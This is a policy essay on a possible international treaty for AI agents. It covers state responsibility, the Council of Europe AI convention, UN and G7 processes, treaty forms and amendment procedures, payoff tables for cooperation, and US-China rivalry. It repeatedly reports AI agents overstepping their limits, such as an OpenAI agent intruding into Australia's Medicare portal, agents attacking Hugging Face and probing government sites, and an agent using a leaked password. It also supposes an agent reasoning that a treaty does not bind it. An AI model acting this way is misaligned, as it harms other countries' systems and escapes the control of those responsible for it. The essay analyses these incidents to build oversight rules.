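If the scan crashes a ward's monitors, E will want to hold A responsible. The general rules on attribution probably allow this, but the International Law Commission wrote that an act of a state must involve some human action or omission. Maas and Olasunkanmi think deploying and instructing the agent can meet that condition. They reject giving agents legal personality under international law, because that would put a separate legal entity between A and the damage. They would instead count the agent's acts as A's, since it depends entirely on A's computers and A can switch it off.

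It would be simpler and safer for the treaty to state that the acts of any agent a party deploys are that party's acts. This would also close a loophole in which an agent could reason that the treaty binds only states and so does not apply to it.

An agent's reading of the treaty guides only its own conduct. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty could set up a human tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. The tribunal could rule after an incident or decide hypothetical cases in advance, and the hospital scan would be a good first case. The parties could also correct a misreading by adopting an agreed interpretation, which Article 31 requires agents to take into account. A tribunal that strays too far from what governments intended may lose their support. The United States accused the World Trade Organization's appeal body of exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment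 of new members, and as a result the body stopped hearing cases in 2019.

A tribunal may need months to decide, and meanwhile thousands of copies of the same agent could repeat the same mistake. The treaty should therefore let E demand that A immediately stop the disputed kind of scan until the tribunal rules. A's government would have to send that order, and later the ruling, to every agent it runs.

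## Existing AI agreements and the possible forms of a new one

The closest existing text to a treaty for AI agents is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first binding treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. As a framework convention, it sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements.

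### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The convention covers AI systems from design to retirement if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its definition of an AI system is close to the one in the EU's AI Act and would include an agent that edits a land register.

Most of the convention's duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards goals such as equality, privacy, transparency or accountability for harm. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, the convention creates no new human rights, and a state may comply through existing laws.

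The articles on remedies are more specific. Suppose a city council's AI system denies a woman housing benefit. If the decision significantly affects her rights, her state should make sure the council has documented the system, she can get enough information to contest the decision, and she can complain to an authority. States must also manage the risks of AI systems throughout their use and consider whether to ban some uses.

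A state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can apply the convention's principles to them in full, as Norway has promised, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen. According to the explanatory report, these measures may be voluntary.

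The convention does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Each member must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Members must also report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all members, within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a government or order it to change its law. States in a dispute must try to settle it through negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on.

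### The bargaining over companies and national security

These gaps result from a trade between governments. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Berlin think tank GPPi, reconstructs the talks from seven interviews, mostly with participants. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States was an observer without a vote. The Commission slowed them until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because it did not want a treaty that clashed with the AI Act, then a draft.

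The Commission wanted the convention to cover private companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. American negotiators could accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, since Congress had not authorised anything wider. Canada, Japan and Britain supported them, and the Americans largely won. The Commission did secure the duty of each state to declare what it will do about its companies. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally.

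The two sides swapped roles on national security. The United States wanted to include it, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. EU members regard security as a national matter and had just taken it out of the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it, and the United States gave way.

After a working draft appeared in July 2023, companies could see that it would place no direct duties on them, so they had little need to lobby and their attendance fell considerably. Civil society groups objected to both exemptions, but governments had excluded them from the drafting group.

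Many European governments thought a modest agreement with many members was worth more than an ambitious one with few. That choice is defensible, but it depends on many countries joining, which has not happened so far.

### Twenty-one signatories and one ratification

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and no other ratification appears to have followed by early December.

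The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, because the EU signed for all 27. The three will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. If three of them and Japan ratified on 10 December, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

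That is an easy threshold, and Hoxtell expects the convention to reach it. However, Hoxtell thinks the United States is very unlikely to ratify it under President Trump, and warns that the treaty may end up purely European if no major countries from outside Europe join. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. Countries that did not take part can join only if they are invited and every existing party agrees.

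### The convention applied to agents

The convention would have done little about the Medicare intrusion even if it had been in force for both the United States and Australia, which helped negotiate it but has not signed. OpenAI is a private company, so the United States could have relied on voluntary measures. The model was also internal, so the research exemption could have applied. Australia could have responded that the test might have interfered with someone's rights, but that would be hard to show because the agent reached aggregated statistics and no patient records.

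One article comes close to a duty to warn. It requires members to exchange information on AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including effects that arise in research or in the private sector, but only "as appropriate". It provides no contact point and sets no deadline, so a notice in September would have complied as well as one in June.

The convention applies more clearly when a government runs the agent. Country A's tax authority, whose agent logged in to E's company register with a leaked password, is a public authority. If A had hired a data firm for the search, the convention would cover the firm too, since the explanatory report includes companies working under a public contract. A treaty on agents could use the convention's phrase "private actors acting on their behalf" to make A responsible for such contractors without proof that it controlled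 them.

Even so, E would have trouble using the convention against A. The convention relies on each state's existing human rights obligations, which mostly protect people under that state's control, but the owners named in the register live in E. It does not forbid an agent from entering a foreign computer, settle which country's courts may hear the case, or require A to hand over logs. The convention governs how a state treats people affected by AI, while most disputes over agents concern what one country's software does to another country's systems.

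The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on agents is possible. Its drafters would have to add almost all of the substance.

### What the non-binding processes have produced

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up, by consensus, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The panel presented a preliminary report, written in three months. In it, the panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

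EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements governments made there. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's. *Dialogue as Governance* identifies wider access to the technology as the one theme on which governments might commit to something. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments put help with building national capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first.

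Agents came up mainly in that argument about access. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, told the meeting that developing countries lack the means to test and audit AI systems, and that the rise of agents has widened the gap, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. A treaty right to demand an agent's logs is of little use to a ministry that cannot read them. The delegates could not discuss the Medicare intrusion, which had happened less than three weeks before the meeting, because OpenAI had not yet documented it.

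The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate covers only that one further session, while the panel's runs for three years. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate other bodies rather than write new rules.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has concentrated on companies. Its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should test their systems, watch for incidents after release and share what they learn. Companies can publish their answers to a common questionnaire. Brookings' participants discussed a 2026 update that draws on more sources of data, and efforts to get companies to use the OECD's classification of incidents. A shared classification would help governments compare notices about agents.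 But a company that follows the code has no legal duty to tell Australia that its agent has been inside an Australian server.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries build their AI industries. No Western country and few African ones took part, and speakers at the Brookings meeting considered it more display than commitment. According to The Next Web (2026), China also promotes its ideas through the UN, the BRICS group of large emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

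The most specific demand came from more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, who called in September 2025 for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments, but the organisers' examples include a ban on releasing agents that can attack critical infrastructure without human control. Governments have not reached such an agreement, with under four weeks left before the deadline.

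On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so the compact would have a better membership than the Council of Europe's convention. So far it is only an announcement, and G20 statements are not binding. The part on disclosing incidents would be the most useful for agents, especially if governments set a deadline for disclosure.

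### Four forms for a treaty on agents

Governments that want binding rules could write one detailed treaty, a framework convention with protocols or annexes, an agreement among a small group of states, or an agreement between two states.

| Form | Entry into force | Updating | Non-members | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed treaty | Slow, because states must accept everything at once | Usually by ratified amendment, though annexes can change faster | No duties under it | Can include compulsory courts |
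| Framework convention | Fairly quick for the general duties, later for each protocol | New protocols for new subjects, annexes for technical detail | A protocol can restrict trade with them | Usually talks and a compliance committee |
| Club | After a handful of ratifications | By agreement among a few members | Members can limit their access to markets | Peer pressure, then suspension |
| Bilateral deal | As soon as the two governments choose | By exchange of letters or a short protocol | No benefit and no duties | Regular meetings |

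### Bringing a treaty into force

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how long a detailed treaty can take. Governments negotiated it for nine years, and it took another 12 to enter into force. If negotiations on a treaty for agents began in 2027 and followed the same timeline, it would bind its members in 2048.

The ozone treaties went faster because governments split the work between two agreements. The 1985 Vienna Convention mostly required governments to cooperate and do research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added limits on CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. It entered into force at the start of 1989 and needed only 11 ratifications, but those states had to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

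A treaty on agents could use a similar condition, based on each country's share of advanced computing. This would keep the treaty from binding only countries with few developers, but it would also give the United States a veto, because American companies own most of that computing. The treaty banning nuclear tests gives a veto to each of 44 named states, all of which must ratify it, and it is still not in force 30 years after its adoption. Requiring only a small number of ratifications, from any states, would be safer. Affected states could then at least begin with duties they can carry out alone, such as keeping logs and checking agents' credentials at their own registers.

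A deal between two governments avoids the problem. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to stop their warships harassing each other, and it took effect the same day. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is also bilateral, though it is not a treaty. But if fifty states each wanted a bilateral deal with all the others, they would need 1,225 deals.

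### Keeping it up to date

An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. This protects governments from unexpected changes, but one busy parliament can delay an amendment for everyone. Such a procedure would be nearly useless for rules about software that changes every few months.

Shipping had the same difficulty. Under the 1960 safety convention, two-thirds of the members had to accept an amendment before it took effect, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever did. Most governments had failed to reply rather than rejected them.

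The 1974 version therefore counts silence as acceptance instead of refusal, a method called tacit acceptance. A committee adopts a change to the technical annex by a two-thirds majority. The change counts as accepted after a fixed period of at least a year, unless more than a third of the members, or members with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. It takes effect six months later but does not bind a state that objected in time. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt new rules on ship and port security in December 2002 and had them in force by July 2004.

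Suppose a treaty on agents has an annex listing what operators must log. In March 2028, its members find that agents have begun hiring other agents through a channel that isn't on the list. Under the shipping procedure, an amendment adding that channel would bind most members by September 2029. That is still slow for AI, so the drafters might shorten the periods to a total of six months and publish voluntary guidance in the meantime.

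Governments will accept this only for technical matters. Few parliaments would let a committee create a new crime or a new kind of liability because nobody objected in time. The Montreal Protocol makes a similar division. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind even those that voted against them. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment that each state ratifies for itself. A detailed treaty can also have flexible annexes. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its strictest schedule 20 months after the poisoning in England, without reopening the treaty.

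In a treaty on agents, the duties to warn, to stop after a refusal and to hand over logs belong in the main text. An annex could set out the format of credentials, the contents of a notice and how long logs must be kept.

### States that stay outside

An operator can avoid a treaty's rules by moving to a state that has not joined. The Montreal Protocol discouraged states from staying out by restricting trade with them. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later also exports to them and imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted if it showed that it kept to the protocol's limits anyway. South Korea, whose manufacturers needed access to members' markets, joined in 1992. Every UN member has now joined, partly also because a fund pays developing countries' costs.

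Members of a treaty on agents could require their banks, marketplaces and public registers to refuse agents registered in a non-member state, at least when the agent tries to move money or change a record. This would be harder to enforce than a restriction on imported goods, which customs officers can inspect, because an agent can reach a public web page through a rented server in a member state. The measure would therefore be effective only where a service already requires credentials.

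A treaty on agents would also have to comply with trade law. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, because the United States had applied it in an arbitrary and discriminatory way. In 2001 the appeal body accepted a revised version that admitted shrimp from countries whose protection was comparably effective. The treaty should likewise admit operators from non-members with comparable rules.

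Such measures suit a large club better than a small one. If two rival clubs each shut out the other's agents, companies would have to choose between them or run separate agents for each. There are early signs of such a split. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, and China's new organisation had 29 a month later. Neither has rules on agents, but Brookings' participants worried that the two groups together would push other countries to think in terms of two camps. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different technical standards for agents.

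### Settling disputes

The law of the sea convention is unusual in letting a member bring many kinds of case against another without asking its consent each time. China still refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and it rejects the 2016 award. Such a clause helps weaker states get a ruling, but it may also keep a powerful state from ratifying.

The Montreal Protocol relies more on a ten-member committee that investigates failures to comply, including those that governments report themselves. In 1995, Russia warned that it would miss the deadline for ending production of CFCs. The treaty's other members arranged money to close its factories and restricted its exports of the chemicals in the meantime, and production stopped in 2000. A government whose companies' agents keep entering foreign servers may be willing to stop them but lack inspectors,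 and a similar committee could arrange training before anyone threatened a penalty.

Neither method is fast enough for an agent that is still running, so the operator's state should have to suspend the agent on request and contest the request afterwards, as with the disputed hospital scans. To discourage careless requests, the treaty could make the requesting state pay for the interruption if the logs show that the agent had done nothing wrong.

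## Is a treaty needed, and would states accept it?

The form of a treaty matters only if governments want binding rules in the first place. Supporters of a treaty on AI agents can put their case in four steps:

1. AI agents harm people and institutions in other countries.
2. National law cannot reach enough of that harm.
3. Voluntary norms do not close the gap.
4. A treaty would close enough of it to justify the cost of negotiating and obeying one.

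A sceptic needs to refute only one step in the argument for a treaty, and can begin with the first by pointing out that the harm has been small. OpenAI's agent read some program files in the Medicare portal and left behind a test file. Most of the documented incidents came from research and testing, many of them at OpenAI, which can change how it runs its tests without a treaty.

Supporters can answer that people know only about the incidents somebody noticed, and that OpenAI needed about eight weeks to document this one. That is true, but it does not justify every kind of treaty. Even rare incidents justify a contact point and a duty to send a short notice, because both are small burdens. Justifying an international inspectorate would take evidence of much worse harm than anyone has yet published.

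### Existing law and the rules of large markets

The Partnership on AI's case for relying on existing law is a reasonable answer to the second step. Australia could probably sue OpenAI in Australian courts, and the company apologised and cooperated without any treaty.

The gaps in existing law are mostly procedural. It did not require anyone to warn Australia by a certain date, and it does not require country A to keep an agent's logs for country E. Judges could in time interpret due diligence to include such duties, but they cannot set up a contact point and staff it at night. The objection therefore holds against a treaty that would only restate general principles, but not against one that sets deadlines and names who must answer a request.

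Sceptics can also argue that the rules of large markets spread without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect. A company that must meet European rules often finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. After the EU required phones to have a USB-C charging port, Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023. Other governments may also copy European laws.

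This effect has yet to appear for AI, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. Many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. Software is also easier to vary by country than a charging port. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but held them back from iPhones in the EU until the following spring.

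Market rules are also a weak protection against agents because they mainly protect customers, and the people an agent harms abroad are often not customers of any company involved. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, was not on sale anywhere. The EU could in principle close its market to any company that fails to contain its internal agents, but Australia's market is probably too small for the same threat to work.

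### Voluntary standards and trade agreements

The best counterexample to the third step is the Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members that sets standards against money laundering. Its standards are not legally binding, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. The Cayman Islands went on the list in February 2021, tightened its supervision and came off in October 2023.

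Non-binding rules can evidently change behaviour if ignoring them costs money. Ignoring the present norms on AI and on states' conduct online carries no such cost. A similar list of countries that fail to supervise their AI operators would be a real alternative to a treaty, though governments would still have to agree on who compiles it and on what evidence.

Kushe and Mugdha challenge the fourth step. They consider a global AI treaty improbable, "if not impossible", and would put AI rules into trade agreements instead. They propose, among other things, a reciprocal duty to report AI incidents that may cross borders, which is very close to what Australia needed. The United States and Australia have had a free trade agreement since 2005, so they could add such a duty without any other country's agreement. Trade agreements also bring benefits that a partner can suspend.

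Free trade agreements would leave gaps in coverage. The United States and China do not have one, and the land register case involved five countries, any two of which might lack one. It is also doubtful whether a trade clause would cover a research run with nothing for sale. A reporting clause between two allies could still show other governments how small the burden is, and they could then copy the clause into a treaty.

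### When restraint pays

Governments that accept all four steps may still refuse to sign, or may sign and cheat. An example with invented numbers shows why. States A and B each earn 10 from their AI agent industries if they do not restrict operators, and 8 if they make operators contain their agents. Agents from an unrestricted industry do damage worth 5 in the other state.

| | B controls its operators | B leaves them free |
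|---|---|---|
| **A controls its operators** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| **A leaves them free** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A gets 2 more by leaving its operators free, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each therefore ends up with 5, although both would prefer 8.

A promise to control operators changes this only if breaking it has a cost. Suppose that a state caught cheating loses some of its trade with the other. While B keeps its promise, A can expect the following:

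| Chance that B detects cheating | Trade A loses if caught | A's average result from cheating | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 9 | Cheat |
| 75% | 4 | 7 | Keep the promise and get 8 |
| 25% | 12 | 7 | Keep the promise and get 8 |

A state does better by showing restraint when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 2, the amount it would save by cheating. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for poor detection, which is useful because agents are hard to verify. But trade penalties also hurt the state that imposes them, and A may not believe B's threat to impose a penalty that would hurt both equally.

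Governments also deal with each other year after year. If B responds to A's cheating by freeing its own operators, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. That may be enough to deter A from cheating, provided that B notices.

The result changes again if uncontrolled agents do damage at home. If A's free operators also reduce A's own payoff by 3, A does better by controlling them whatever B does, so it has reason to do so without a treaty. This is partly true of the United States. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, and other agents probed American government websites.

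### Rivalry between the United States and China

The two governments with the most influence over AI agents talk about rules very differently. In a July speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date" that would give the United Nations an important role and always keep AI under human control. He also opposed stretching national security too far in AI, probably referring to American export controls.

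Around his September summit with Xi, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Trump and Xi repeated their positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again asked for human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). BigGo Finance reports that Trump also said he would not allow strong rules meant to suppress the technology.

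China's position commits it to less than it seems to, because Xi did not say what the framework would require, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States is more open to shared rules than it seems. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported in May that US officials increasingly saw a possible need for shared rules with China, while they used export controls to slow it down. By November the two governments had agreed on an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, on human involvement in major military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

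The United States and China are still competing over AI. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said America's lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne.

Rivals have still made treaties when they shared a narrower interest. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Vietnam War because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The United States and China both have reason to fear that one of them will mistake an accident, or the actions of a third party's agent, for an attack by the other. That shared fear supports a duty to warn and a duty to stop an agent on request, but it gives much less support to a treaty under which each would inspect the other's laboratories.

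### Technology blocs

In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) argues that a few companies have so much control over advanced chips, computing and leading models that neither national regulators nor trade rules can restrain them. Governments have responded with export controls, bans on foreign platforms, and selective alliances that bring companies in as partners. Weymouth calls these alliances "techno-blocs" and thinks they are replacing common rules with bargains that exclude outsiders.

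The newest example is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, part of the American-led Pax Silica group. The first reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine governments. The State Department lists ten, as does Combs (2026) in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

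*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a US-led declaration whose signatories agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared task. The declaration covers materials, software, know-how, ports and energy systems. The State Department proposed five working groups, but the text creates no binding export controls and no common list of restricted technologies. Several European governments were likely to sign within days, though some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles. Three days later, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that cooperation should be open "rather than exclusive or fragmented".

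Weymouth notes that a state can belong to several blocs at once, and some of these signatories do. India and the United Arab Emirates are also members of BRICS, and in July Xi promised an AI cooperation centre for the group. The declaration concerns supplies, so a signatory could join a treaty on how agents behave abroad without breaching the declaration. Rival blocs reached a similar agreement in 1972, on liability for falling satellites. The larger danger is still that rival blocs shut out each other's agents.

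### The US Senate and other routes

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 votes in a full Senate. In December 2012, the UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed with 61 votes in favor and 38 against. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) passed the Senate by the same vote in November 1993 because President Clinton had submitted it as an ordinary bill, which needed only a majority in each house.

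| Route | Who must agree | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved by 74 to 26 in 1997 | 34 senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by law | The president and a majority of both houses | NAFTA, 1993 | Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate |
| Agreement under existing law | The president | Minamata Convention on mercury, 2013 | It can promise only what current law allows |
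| Non-binding commitment | The president | The incident channel with China, 2026 | A later president can ignore it |

An ordinary law looks like the most suitable way for the United States to approve an agreement on AI agents. Congress would have to pass a law anyway to make companies report incidents and hand over logs, and it could approve the agreement in the same bill. In the Council of Europe talks, American negotiators refused wider duties on companies because Congress had not authorised them.

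A president acting alone could still accept duties that fall on the government itself. These might include staffing a contact point, passing on reports that companies send voluntarily, and controlling federal agencies' own AI agents. That would be a modest start, but it would have given OpenAI an official channel for its warning to Australia.

Other governments will worry that the United States may join a treaty on AI agents and later leave. Trump has withdrawn the country twice from the Paris climate agreement, which the Senate had never voted on. But Senate approval would offer limited reassurance, since in 2020 Trump also withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

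### Slow negotiations and powerful companies

Most treaties take years to complete, while AI agents change within months. Delegates finished the Council of Europe's AI convention in spring 2024. That October, Anthropic released one of the first publicly available models that could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The convention's definition is broad enough to cover such agents, so finishing before the release did little harm. It would have done far more if the drafters had written rules for the products of 2024.

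A treaty on agents can reduce the problem in the same way, because entering a server after being refused access will mean much the same thing in 2035, whatever model does it. Diplomats can also negotiate a narrow text quickly, as they did in the five months after Chernobyl.

Companies' control of the technology is harder to overcome. Weymouth calls the leading firms "digital warlords", citing figures that Nvidia supplied 92 per cent of graphics chips for data centres and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had 65 per cent of contract chipmaking. Wilkinson and colleagues add that most regulators lack the staff and computing power to test advanced models themselves. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which they estimate is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

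Daugirdas thinks governments remain in charge. In 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it objected to the limits the company had placed on the use of its AI. In 2021 China's crackdown on its technology platforms reduced their market value by about a trillion dollars.

Governments can coerce AI companies, but they often do not know when they should. In July 2026 no American regulator could have acted on the Medicare intrusion, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs and OpenAI had not yet found it. Both of Daugirdas's examples also involve governments coercing domestic companies, and Australia had no comparable power over OpenAI.

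### States that profit from weak rules

Some states could gain by hosting operators that other countries would restrict. Weymouth describes how digital companies move profits to low-tax countries easily because their main assets are intangible. As with flags of convenience for ships, a small country might earn useful fees by registering operators with little scrutiny.

In the payoff example, a state lost 2 by controlling operators. A haven might lose most of its hosting income, say 6, so the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty would have to exceed 6 to deter it from cheating. If its partners detected cheating half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 12.

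Tax law offers a partial solution to the problem of havens. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits. If a haven charges less, other countries where the company operates can collect the difference, so companies gain little from the haven's low rate. Similarly, operators of AI agents would gain little by moving to a haven if banks and public registers refused unregistered agents. But exemptions can weaken such a scheme. The United States later obtained one from the tax agreement's main rules for American multinationals.

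### Access and a voice for poorer states

Many poorer governments are more eager to get AI than to restrain it. Wilkinson and colleagues find that these governments largely depend on technology from the United States or China and put access to computing and data ahead of regulation. China has responded to this demand. In July Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, as well as an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

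If the 5,000 places offered were divided evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get only about 37, or seven or eight a year. Members of a treaty on agents could match that offer fairly cheaply. They could also pay for a shared laboratory to read logs for governments without their own specialists.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and cooperation in developing it. Many members complain that they have received too little, but nearly every country has joined.

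Money alone may not persuade developing states to accept a treaty. Daugirdas recounts how they led the World Health Organization (WHO) to adopt rules on its dealings with companies and foundations, after the Gates Foundation had become the WHO's second-largest contributor. The same governments would probably distrust a treaty whose technical annexes came mainly from AI companies' engineers. Giving them equal votes on those annexes would help, as would paying for their experts to attend the meetings.

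### Would a crisis change governments' minds?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will overcome these obstacles. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. A visible shock can hold the public's attention and weaken the people who normally block decisions, but the opportunity soon passes. Without wishing for a crisis, they want governments to have treaty texts and emergency procedures ready in case one comes.

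They support this with Chernobyl, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Of these, only Chernobyl quickly led to a treaty. The financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and to the Basel III standards for banks, but neither is a treaty, though both matter. Members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement and left its most disputed part, on sharing samples and vaccines, for a later annex.

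WannaCry is the most awkward case for the argument, and the closest to AI agents. On 12 May 2017 this self-spreading program began locking the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanding payment. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already called for a treaty, a "Digital Geneva Convention", in February, and he repeated the call two days after the attack.

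In June a UN group of experts from 25 countries failed to agree even on a report about how international law applies online. Days later a second attack, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine and did damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. Governments still made no treaty to restrain such attacks. Wilkinson and colleagues reasonably count WannaCry as a partial success, because national cyber agencies grew stronger and governments became clearer about unacceptable conduct, but these gains fall far short of binding rules.

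The two crises led to different results largely because governments had less to give up after Chernobyl than after WannaCry. The Chernobyl convention required them to do little more than notify others of an accident, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons was optional. Its drafters could also build on guidelines for such notices that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. A treaty after WannaCry would have had to restrict hacking by the same states that needed to agree to it. The attackers had used a tool that the US National Security Agency developed and then lost, and Washington and London blamed North Korea for the attack.

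The mid-2026 intrusions by agents are more like Chernobyl in this respect, because no government is known to have ordered them. A duty to report such accidents would hardly hinder intelligence services. Governments could draft it now, without needing a disaster to justify it.

Chatham House suggests that drafters could leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until states decide whether to bring a prepared text into force. This would work for a notification clause, which raises few of these questions. It would work badly for compensation, because states would be arguing about who pays just after an agent had done serious damage, when one state already expected to pay and another to be paid.
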